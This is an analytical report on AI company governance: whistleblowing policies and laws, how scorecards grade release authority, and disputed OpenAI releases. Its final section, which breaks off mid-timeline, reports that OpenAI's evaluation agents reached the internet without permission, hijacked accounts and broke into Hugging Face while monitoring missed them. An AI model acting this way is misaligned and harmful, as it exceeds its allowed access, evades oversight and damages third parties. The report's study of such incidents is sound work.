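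AIWI checked OpenAI's policy against the California law and found four commitments missing from the text: the monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, an annual notice to employees of their rights, and a separate route for cases that involve senior leaders. OpenAI may do all four in practice, but an employee reading the policy would not know to expect them. However, OpenAI does not restrict its anonymous channel to covered employees, which AIWI takes as a sign that the company interprets the law generously.

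Federal law gives less protection to people who use internal channels. AIWI cites the Supreme Court's ruling in *Digital Realty*, which held that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank financial reform law don't protect somebody who reports only to their employer and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. However, about three quarters of the people who won SEC whistleblower awards had also started internally. Because most whistleblowers begin inside the company, most victims of retaliation would have reported internally first even if doing so carried no extra risk.

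Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover current and former employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found it unclear in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* what form new AI legislation would take. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

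Another proposal, a House package, might displace the state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, cites the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the package's two authors, as saying it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. No part of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September. Whether employees kept their state protections would depend on the final text.

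AIWI reports that the EU's Whistleblowing Directive covers violations of the AI Act. OpenAI's EU appendix extends protection to former employees, job applicants, suppliers, shareholders and others. It also lists conditions under which European law may protect somebody who goes public, including that an authority or the company failed to act on an earlier report in time, that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, and that the person reasonably fears reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or destroyed evidence. The EU rules are more generous than American ones about whom staff may tell. But as OpenAI describes them, they protect reports of potential breaches of EU law, so staff who object to a lawful release would still struggle to qualify.

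### AIWI's two levels of transparency

A written policy can't help an employee choose a safe channel if the company keeps it secret. AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, and rates six companies on how much they disclose.

At Level 0, a company reveals little more than that a policy exists. At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself, with details such as who and what it covers, how investigations work and how long they take, whether staff can appeal, and whether its promises are enforceable. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, what came of them, how many people complained of retaliation, what share of those who reported have since left, and whether staff trust the process. AIWI rates only transparency, so a company could reach Level 2 even if the figures it publishes show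 that its whistleblowers fare badly.

On AIWI's ratings page, only OpenAI reaches Level 1 and no company reaches Level 2, but two careful raters using AIWI's definitions could disagree about both OpenAI and Anthropic. AIWI's description of Level 1 includes an appeal process, a clear statement that the policy's promises are enforceable, and detail on independence. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy lacks the first two and has too little of the third, yet still rated it Level 1. AIWI calls these items examples, so it can excuse some gaps, but it does not specify how many. Anthropic falls short of Level 1, probably because its policy is narrow in scope, although in December 2025 AIWI counted it as the second company to publish a policy and described such publication as Level 1.

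The requirements for Level 2 are not unusual. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. When Anthropic first published its policy, it committed to monitoring compliance through internal and external reviews. AIWI noted that publishing the results of those reviews could make Anthropic the first AI company to reach Level 2.

### A score made of 29 items

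The Future of Life Institute rates what the policies contain as well as how transparent they are. Its policy quality score has 29 items in five groups: reporting channels (eight items), protections for whistleblowers (seven), investigations (five), governance of the reporting system (five) and AI safety (four). The institute derived most of the items from international standards and the EU directive, then added its own for AI. It rates each item from 0 to 10, using published documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and gives a 0 when it has no information.

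The published averages match the result of averaging the items in each group and then averaging the five group averages. An item therefore counts for more if its group is small. Raising one AI safety item from 0 to 10 adds 0.5 to a company's overall score, while the same change to a reporting-channel item adds 0.25. The institute gives no reason for weighting the AI safety item twice as heavily, and the difference may only reflect how many items fitted under each heading.

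Scoring missing information as 0 encourages companies to disclose, but it gives a company with no rule on how long to keep reports the same score as one that has a good rule and never mentioned it. The effect is largest in the system governance group, which makes up a fifth of the overall score. Meta's 10 for staff training is the only score above zero in that group, but outsiders know almost nothing about these practices, and the other companies may well train their investigators and store case files securely.

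### Recalculating Google's average

The table below compares the published averages with averages recalculated from the 29 items. Winter 2025 scores come from the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026, published | Summer 2026, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.85 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 5.65 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.38 |
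| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 4.74 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.17 |

Google's four AI safety items each score 10 in Summer 2026, so the group average should also be 10, but the institute prints 9. Google's other group averages are 6.375 for channels (51 points over eight items), 7.857 for protections (55 over seven), 5 for investigations (25 over five) and 0 for system governance. Averaging the five groups gives Google 5.85 with the correct 10. With the printed 9, the result is 5.646, which the institute rounded to 5.6. Anthropic's score is exactly 5.65, which the institute rounded to 5.7.

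Anthropic overtook Google between the two editions according to the published numbers, but after the correction Google keeps the lead it had in Winter 2025.

The mistake probably came from an old cell in the spreadsheet. In Winter 2025, Google's AI safety items scored 10, 10, 8 and 8, which do average 9. The same seems to have happened to xAI, whose published averages match the winter ones even though several of its items changed. Mistral, which is new to the index, has an average of 0.5 in the table, but its items average 0.1. Its published averages match those of Alibaba, in the neighbouring column.

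Google's lead still means little, because if all 29 items counted equally, Google would have 171 points out of 290, Anthropic 170 and OpenAI 169. The score can separate these three companies from xAI, and with less confidence from Meta, but it cannot rank the three against each other.

The three scores are also based on different kinds of evidence. The institute lists published policies as its source for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the company survey for Google. Most of Google's score, the highest of the three at 5.85, therefore depends on what the company says about documents that outsiders cannot inspect. AIWI mentions an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three. That evaluation may have used different criteria, but it is a reason not to treat a score based on a company's own answers as equal to one based on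 a public text.

### Why individual scores moved

A score can change because a company rewrote its policy, because the institute saw different evidence, or because it judged the same evidence differently. Comparing the two editions item by item shows examples of all three.

OpenAI's 2024 policy set no deadlines for responding to reports, and it scored 0 both for acknowledging reports within seven days and for giving feedback within three months. The 2026 policy added deadlines and scored 10 on each item. This added 0.8 to OpenAI's overall score, more than its net rise from 4.81 to 5.38. But the deadlines apply only to reports of misconduct. An employee who raises an AI safety concern has no more right to a timely answer than before, and the scores do not reflect this difference.

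Anthropic's score for protecting responsible disclosure to the media fell from 10 to 0. In the 2025 survey, the company had claimed full protection for staff who went to outside parties when internal channels failed. By Summer 2026 the institute could read the published policy, and the score probably fell because it found no such protection there. Google made the same claim in 2025 and kept its 10, although it has still not published its policy. OpenAI had also claimed full protection, and its score dropped to 5, which is fair because its policy describes such protection only for the EU.

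Publishing the policy raised Anthropic's accessibility score from 0 to 10 points. Because of the group sizes, that gain raised the overall score by 0.25, while the loss on media disclosure lowered it by 0.29. If publication did cause the loss, Anthropic would have done slightly better on these two items by keeping the policy private.

Meta's overall score rose from 2.2 to 4.7. The company answered the survey in 2026, and its scores went from 0 on all four AI safety items to 10 on three of them. According to the institute, Meta was still developing its protocols for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework, so some of those points may be for protocols that were planned but not yet in place.

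The scores for anonymous two-way reporting, which lets staff report without giving their names and investigators reply without learning who they are, are the hardest to explain. OpenAI fell from 10 to 0 on this item, yet its 2026 policy describes such a system, called the Integrity Line. OpenAI introduced the line in April 2024, and AIWI had praised the two-way option in its review of the old policy. The institute described the item in the same words in both editions. Google and Meta also dropped from 10 to 0, and xAI from 5 to 0, while Anthropic stayed at 10. Four companies are unlikely to have abolished the same feature within months of one another, so either the raters became stricter or somebody entered the numbers wrongly.

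Restoring OpenAI's 10 would raise its average to 5.63, almost level with Anthropic's. However, the institute also gives OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, which AIWI could not find in the policy. If AIWI is right and that score should be 0, the two errors cancel and the published average is correct. The institute may have based the executive-channel score on a survey answer, since OpenAI said in 2025 that staff could report to a board member or committee.

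Two companies offer a rough test of the scoring's consistency. The institute used the same 2025 survey answers to score xAI in both editions, but six of the company's 29 items changed, by one to five points. Alibaba's score was based on its code of ethics, and none of its items changed. A one-point change is understandable on a ten-point scale that does not define the difference between a 3 and a 4, but a drop from 5 to 0 on unchanged evidence is a bigger problem. The institute could make such changes easier to check by printing the clause or survey answer used for each score, with a sentence explaining the number.

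## How do published scorecards grade decision authority?

The 29-item whistleblowing score feeds into a broader governance and accountability grade in the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. Most of the evidence behind that grade concerns whistleblowing, though readers could easily mistake the grade for a measure of whether anyone inside a company can stop a dangerous release. The Index covers that question under other headings. Two other scorecards, one of safety frameworks and one of promises made to the White House, use more explicit scoring rules.

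### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff selected 37 indicators in six domains and applied them to nine companies. They gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and other organisations' assessments. On 20 April they sent the companies a 35-question survey on matters that firms seldom disclose. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral did not, and xAI failed to reply for the first time since the first edition.

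Staff then sorted the evidence into a grading sheet for each domain and gave the sheets to seven outside experts. The panel included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance researcher Robert Trager and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise, so a company's governance grade may come from fewer than seven people.

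A reviewer gives each company one letter grade per domain, from A+ to F. The Future of Life Institute converts the grades to numbers, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A− and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' numbers to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score.

The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain. An expert who knows that one fact matters more than all the others can therefore grade accordingly. It also means two reviewers can give a company the same C for unrelated reasons, one because of its legal structure and the other because of a lawsuit by a former employee.

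### The governance grades

The table shows the descriptions that reviewers received for the governance domain, and where each company ended up.

| Grade | Description given to reviewers | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Clear, enforceable accountability across all levels; strong whistleblowing, legal, and oversight systems | None |
| B | Defined governance roles and accountability measures; minor gaps in enforcement or transparency | Anthropic (B) |
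| C | Basic accountability mechanisms; limited clarity or inconsistent application | OpenAI (C), Google DeepMind (C−) |
| D | Weak governance; vague roles and limited channels for reporting or oversight | Meta (D+), Alibaba Cloud (D−) |
| F | No credible accountability framework; governance absent or nominal | DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai |

These levels are much less precise than those of Cukierman and colleagues, who specified what a banking law had to contain for each score. A reviewer must decide what counts as a "minor" gap or a "basic" mechanism. The descriptions also combine separate criteria, so a company with clear decision-makers but no reporting channel would fit part of the B description and part of the D.

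The letter grades are imprecise because each covers a range of averages, which the institute appears to round down. OpenAI's overall average of 2.28 is listed as a C in the results table, where a C+ requires 2.3, but as a C+ in the text. If the domain grades follow the table's rule, OpenAI's C for governance could represent any average from 2.0 to just under 2.3, and Google DeepMind's C− any from 1.7 to just under 2.0. The two companies could be almost level or more than half a grade point apart. An F covers every average below 0.7, so some reviewers may have given a failing company a D.

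Three of the four indicators in the governance domain concern whistleblowing: how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes, the 29-item quality score, and the company's reporting culture. The fourth is legal structure, where the institute looks for binding commitments that would let a company put safety ahead of profit. For Google DeepMind, the institute notes only that the company is for-profit and part of Google, and it writes even less about Meta. For Anthropic, it describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the trust's power over directors. None of the four indicators measures who approves a release, so a company could do well on all of them even if its chief executive alone approved every model.

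### Reviewers' comments on stopping a release

The comments on release authority appear in a different domain, Safety Frameworks, where risk governance is one of four indicators. Anthropic received a B− there, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

Reviewers objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The reviewers also criticised Google DeepMind for a lack of clear decision-making authority, and the institute adds that outsiders cannot tell which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Reviewers noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions. They found that xAI has no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body, which in their view makes its danger thresholds "effectively non-binding".

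Reviewers credited Anthropic for its Responsible Scaling Officer and for outside checks on whether it follows its own procedures. Their main complaint was that it had given up its promise to pause. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have published no safety framework, so reviewers had no release rules to examine.

These comments are more informative than the grades, because a reader who sees only the grades would not learn that the override exists. OpenAI's C+ is one step below Anthropic's B−, but an outsider can't tell how much of that difference is due to the override, because each grade also covers how the company identifies, analyses and treats risks.

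### Grading reporting culture without a staff survey

The institute grades reporting culture by trying to judge whether employees can in fact raise safety concerns without fear. It considers past whistleblowing cases, leaks, departures linked to safety, non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, what leaders say about dissent, and outside evidence on whether staff feel safe to speak. Evidence from the past 24 months is supposed to count double, so that companies benefit from reform.

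Under the institute's notes on best practice, a company should have at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible retaliation case in the last 24 months. None of the nine company entries for this indicator cites such a survey, so reviewers had to judge the climate inside each company mostly from incidents that had become public.

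Public incidents are a poor substitute, partly because many of the listed incidents have little to do with AI safety. Alibaba's entry concerns an employee who accused her manager of sexual assault in 2021 and lost her job that year. Meta's concerns an arbitration ruling that stops a former director from promoting her memoir. One of Google's is a sales employee's claim, which a judge dismissed. The entry most closely related to a product decision is the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI fired an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination.

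An absence of incidents is even harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowers, retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. Some reviewers concluded that there was little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation. The institute treats few leaks as a sign that a company resolves problems internally, but staff who fear their employer also leak less.

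Still, this indicator corrects a weakness of the 29-item score, which checks policy documents and so can't detect whether companies follow them. Meta's policy score more than doubled between editions, yet reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba didn't match their policies.

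A company could meet the 70% mark even if nobody on its evaluation team felt safe to object, because that team would be a small part of the staff. The institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

### SaferAI's percentages

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scores frameworks item by item and gives its reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Risk governance makes up a quarter of the total. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its own Safety Frameworks domain but left the grading to its reviewers.

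Each criterion is scored at one of seven levels. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 25% if it gives limited information. Decent information with important gaps gets 50%, substantial detail with minor gaps 75%, comprehensive detail 90%, and the highest possible standard 100%. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

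Anthropic scored highest for governance with 49%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Google DeepMind (12%), Meta (15%) and xAI (16%) fell below the median of 20%. A company that adopted the best provision found anywhere for each criterion would have scored 75%. Of the four areas, governance had the widest gap between the median and this best-case score. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects a failure to adopt existing practices, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and audit departments.

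The table gives the percentage scores for every item on decision-making, challenge and oversight. The last column shows the highest score among Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA.

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision-making** | | | | | | |
| Defined owner for every key risk | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 75 (Microsoft) |
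| Risk committee at management level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 90 (G42) |
| Protocol for go/no-go decisions | 75 | 75 | 50 | 75 | 10 | 75 (Amazon, G42, Microsoft) |
| Escalation procedure for incidents | 50 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 75 (NVIDIA) |
| **Advice and challenge** | | | | | | |
| Executive risk officer | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 (Cohere, G42, Microsoft) |
| Committee that advises management on risk | 10 | 90 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 (Naver, NVIDIA) |
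| System for tracking risks | 50 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 (NVIDIA) |
| People who can advise and challenge management | 25 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 50 (G42, NVIDIA) |
| Risk reports to senior management and the board | 75 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 (Amazon, G42) |
| Central risk function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 (NVIDIA) |
| **Oversight** | | | | | | |
| Board committee that oversees risk decisions | 25 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 (Naver) |
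| Governing body outside the board | 75 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores describe frameworks that have since changed. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which predates the 2026 revisions. Anthropic scored 25% for a board committee because that version mentioned none, but its board now has one. SaferAI also keeps ratings on its website and had updated them by July 2026.

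The items show that Anthropic had an officer whose duties included approving training and deployment decisions, while OpenAI had a standing committee to advise management. Neither company had both. Under both frameworks, executives made the final decision. At Anthropic, these were the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, it was the leadership, which could also decide without the Safety Advisory Group taking part.

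This may explain why the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised OpenAI, but not Anthropic, for an override. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had no safety committee for its chief executive to override. If a company sets up a committee and admits that leaders can overrule it, critics can cite that provision, even though releasing a dangerous model may be no easier there.

### What earns a high percentage

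None of the 12 items in the table measures whether anyone can stop a release that the chief executive wants. The closest item is the protocol for go/no-go decisions, on which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each scored 75% for having clear criteria and saying who decides. A framework that clearly gave the whole decision to one executive could score just as well. That clarity helps outsiders hold the right person responsible, but it provides no check on that person.

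The two oversight items give credit to bodies with different powers. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its board committee, and the framework lets the board reverse a decision by the leadership. They gave Anthropic 75% for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to consult the Trust on policy changes and send it deployment decisions, with the supporting reports, before a launch. The Trust therefore had a right only to be notified of a particular release, which is much weaker than the power to reverse it. Anthropic still scored higher on oversight overall, 50% to 45%, because OpenAI had no governing body outside its board.

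Under these weights, a change of wording can also raise the score as much as a change of power. Advice and challenge account for 20% of the governance score and have six equally weighted items, while culture accounts for 10% and has three, so each item in either category counts for a thirtieth of the score. If OpenAI gave the Safety Advisory Group a real veto and its score for challenging management rose from 50% to 100%, that item alone would raise its governance score by 1.7 points, from about 35% to 37%.

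OpenAI could gain the same 1.7 points without giving anyone new powers. It scored 25% for "speak-up culture" because its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but doesn't promise protection from retaliation. Microsoft scored 75% for mentioning reporting channels with anonymity and protection from retaliation. OpenAI already offers both under its Raising Concerns Policy, so it could probably match Microsoft by mentioning them in the framework.

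SaferAI chose to read only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish far more than small ones and would otherwise have an advantage. This makes the comparison fairer, but a company's score can change when only the text of its framework has changed. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils with a role in governance. Version 3.0 replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", and the framework's score for advice and challenge fell. The councils may still meet as before, but outsiders have lost one way to check.

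Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. They mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. They argue that companies with undocumented good practices ought to publish them, so a low score is a fair judgement of the framework as a public document. That is reasonable if the aim is to grade accountability to outsiders, but the score still doesn't measure who has real authority.

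They also say they assess whether a process is present, without judging its quality. Yet they define their higher scores by implementation that "appears thorough" or "complete, robust, and mature". Someone who reads only a framework cannot observe implementation, so in practice these scores measure how much detail the company has written.

### Yes-or-no questions

A simpler method is to ask narrow yes-or-no questions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* to check promises that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration. They divided eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an exact phrase from the commitments. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had published enough evidence that it had done what the phrase described, and 0 otherwise.

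The researchers collected each company's main documents, used an AI search engine to look for more, and read the results themselves. They counted only information the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple lowest with 13%.

Many of the indicators are easy to grade. For example, a grader can look up whether a company includes its AI systems in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. The indicator closest to decision rights, "Empower trust and safety teams", is harder to grade, even as a yes-or-no question. A team might count as empowered if it has a large budget, if it can speak to the chief executive, or only if it can delay a launch.

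Wang and colleagues found the wording of the commitments vague in many places and had to develop more specific criteria when scorers disagreed. They recommend that future commitments state both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A company that promises to empower a team, for example, could name the decisions the team may block.

They accept that a two-point scale loses information. A team that can delay a launch by a day and a team with a full veto would both get a 1 for being able to delay it. They reply that several narrow questions can be combined into a finer scale. That helps only if the questions cover the length of a delay and who can end it, and the White House commitments covered neither.

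### When a company publishes nothing

Wang and colleagues and SaferAI give a company 0 when it publishes nothing relevant, and the Future of Life Institute does the same for the 29 whistleblowing items. Under the White House rubric, this practice lowered scores most for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average score there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored 0. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have security reasons for keeping such measures private. They also note that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a 0 doesn't necessarily mean a company broke its promise.

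Companies have less reason to keep release authority secret than network defences, because disclosing which committee may halt a launch gives little help to someone trying to steal a model. A 0 for not disclosing it is therefore fairer than a 0 for not disclosing network defences. Even so, a scorer could record "no information" separately from "no such power", which none of these schemes does in its scores.

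Companies' published statements also need checking. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. According to its entry for xAI, the company dropped its legal status as a benefit corporation (one with a stated public purpose) in May 2024 but was still claiming that status in court a year later.

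### When scorers disagree

The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential. It describes some differences of opinion in words, but readers can't tell from a company's letter grade whether the reviewers agreed. An A, two Cs and an F average to a C, the same as four Cs. Confidentiality may make experts more willing to be frank, and the institute could keep it while publishing the highest and lowest grades without names.

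At SaferAI, one researcher scored all the governance criteria first. Two others then reviewed the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. Stelling and colleagues publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company or a critic can challenge any of them. Theirs is the most open of the three schemes. But the team's agreement after discussion does not show inter-rater reliability, because the reviewers had already seen the first researcher's scores. Bloom and colleagues used a much stricter test, in which a second interviewer spoke to a different manager.

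Comparing scorecards gives a rough idea of how much the results depend on the method. The Future of Life Institute ranks Google DeepMind above Meta and Meta above xAI for governance, while SaferAI ranks them in the opposite order. The two scorecards cover different dates and evidence, so both could be right, but a reader who saw only one would think the ranking was more settled than it is.

xAI scores higher than Google DeepMind because of its culture items, according to a recalculation from SaferAI's item scores. Without those items, xAI would have 10.0 points and Google DeepMind 10.4. Culture makes up a tenth of the weight but contributes 5.8 of xAI's 15.8 points, mostly from statements in xAI's framework about taking risk seriously, possibly surveying staff and protecting whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI's whistleblowing policy 1.0 out of 10.

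## Who decided in practice when releases were disputed?

Scorecards compare what AI companies have written. Much less is public about what directors, executives and staff did when they disagreed over a model, and most of it concerns OpenAI. Several former OpenAI leaders testified under oath in the spring of 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company then published an account of the warnings it had missed. Its rivals may have had as many disputes that outsiders don't know about.

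### The board against the chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, told the jury that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of such a board. The directors may dismiss the chief executive if they conclude that he is not advancing the mission. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018, testified that she had believed OpenAI's structure would help it resist investor pressure (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But the structure worked only if management kept the board informed.

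The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November. They said publicly that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as quoted in AI Productivity's *Murati's Deposition Fills In New Details on Altman's 2023 Firing*. Under oath, McCauley described resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns that senior managers had raised, and said the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

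The staff objected to Altman's dismissal, with nearly the whole company threatening to resign, and he returned after five days. McCauley said the directors had heard that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, were calling employees to tell them about "an evil coup". According to a report that Sarkari Forms reposted, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had understood Altman's return to be the best way to keep the company from disintegrating. An employee could hold that view and still think the board was right about Altman. McCauley and another independent director resigned, and Campbell worried that their replacements had less experience with safety.

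In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board loses real authority because it knows less than its managers. OpenAI's directors complained of poor information, but they had enough to decide to dismiss the chief executive, and they did so. They lost the dispute because the employees, who had no formal say in who ran the company, could make the decision too damaging to keep. The same weakness may affect any board whose last resort is to dismiss a popular chief executive, including Anthropic's, which its Trust helps to elect. Counting dissent as a sign of caution can also mislead, since the largest staff objection at any AI company in these cases supported the executive whom the board distrusted.

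The evidence is good for this subject, because several people testified under oath and nobody disputes the main events. But former directors have a reason to defend their decision, and press reports of testimony can be wrong. Bloomberg Government reported that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, recalled Musk "creating chaos" among executives. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that she said this about Altman, which fits the rest of her testimony much better.

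OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to his own AI company, xAI. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Musk had claimed that OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to distrust Altman.

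### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a safety review?

Some of the directors' distrust concerned safety approvals. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models and some changes to existing ones. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of OpenAI's GPT-4, was about whether it needed this review.

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he was telling the truth, she answered "No," according to TechYes (2026), which reproduces The Verge's report. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel. McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo and misrepresented the legal department's position. They were probably describing the same episode, although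 in these reports only McCauley names the model.

It is harder to establish whether the safety board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo before its launch. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman released it without a safety review. Molo asked Schizer to assume this, and Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. Schizer, who was paid $1,500 an hour, was giving an opinion on facts that Molo still had to prove. Murati's answer is much stronger evidence, but only of what Altman told her. It doesn't show whether the model was reviewed, because she could still have sent it for review afterwards.

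Earlier, in the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

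If these accounts are right, nobody overrode the safety board. In one case an executive claimed that its review was unnecessary, and in the other he overstated what it had approved. Neither case would appear in a log of overrides, even a complete one. The directors could be misled because they relied on the chief executive to tell them what the safety board had decided. If the safety board had reported to them directly, Toner would not have had to find out later. OpenAI's argument about Musk's motives, even if correct, has no bearing on whether Murati told the truth.

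### GPT-4o and its launch date

When OpenAI launched the model GPT-4o in May 2024, it already had written rules for assessing severe risks in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Two months after the launch, three anonymous employees told the Washington Post that the company had rushed the safety tests to meet the launch date. One said that OpenAI planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release, and that the company "basically failed at the process". According to Ayag's summary of the story for the news site Rappler, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the work had been stressful for staff. The company had arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready to run tests, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

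The employees' complaint that the tests had too little time and the company's answer that it had carried them out could both be true. Someone who checked only whether each test took place might well pass the launch. A better check is whether a bad result could still have moved the date, and the employees' account suggests that it could not. The party is weak evidence that the date was fixed, because the company could have cancelled the party.

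This is the least well documented of the OpenAI cases. The witnesses are anonymous, and their statements do not identify who set the date or approved the release. They spoke after the launch, so it is unclear whether any of them had objected in time to affect it. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches before he resigned, has since given a similar account of the company in general, describing a culture of "perpetual sprints", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He was not talking about GPT-4o in that passage.

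### Who knew about the agents, May to July 2026

The most important decision in the Hugging Face case was whether to stop a test. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and staff on call could halt an evaluation if something looked wrong. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored all the other runs in which models used tools.

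Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The first row is based on work by the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, which The Straits Times covered in September in *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

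| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents hijack two Hugging Face user accounts and send odd files to the site | Nobody at OpenAI, according to Wiedermann-Moeller |
| Late May | Agents use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which staff trace to agents using the message board to move through the network | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
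| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not who was behind it |
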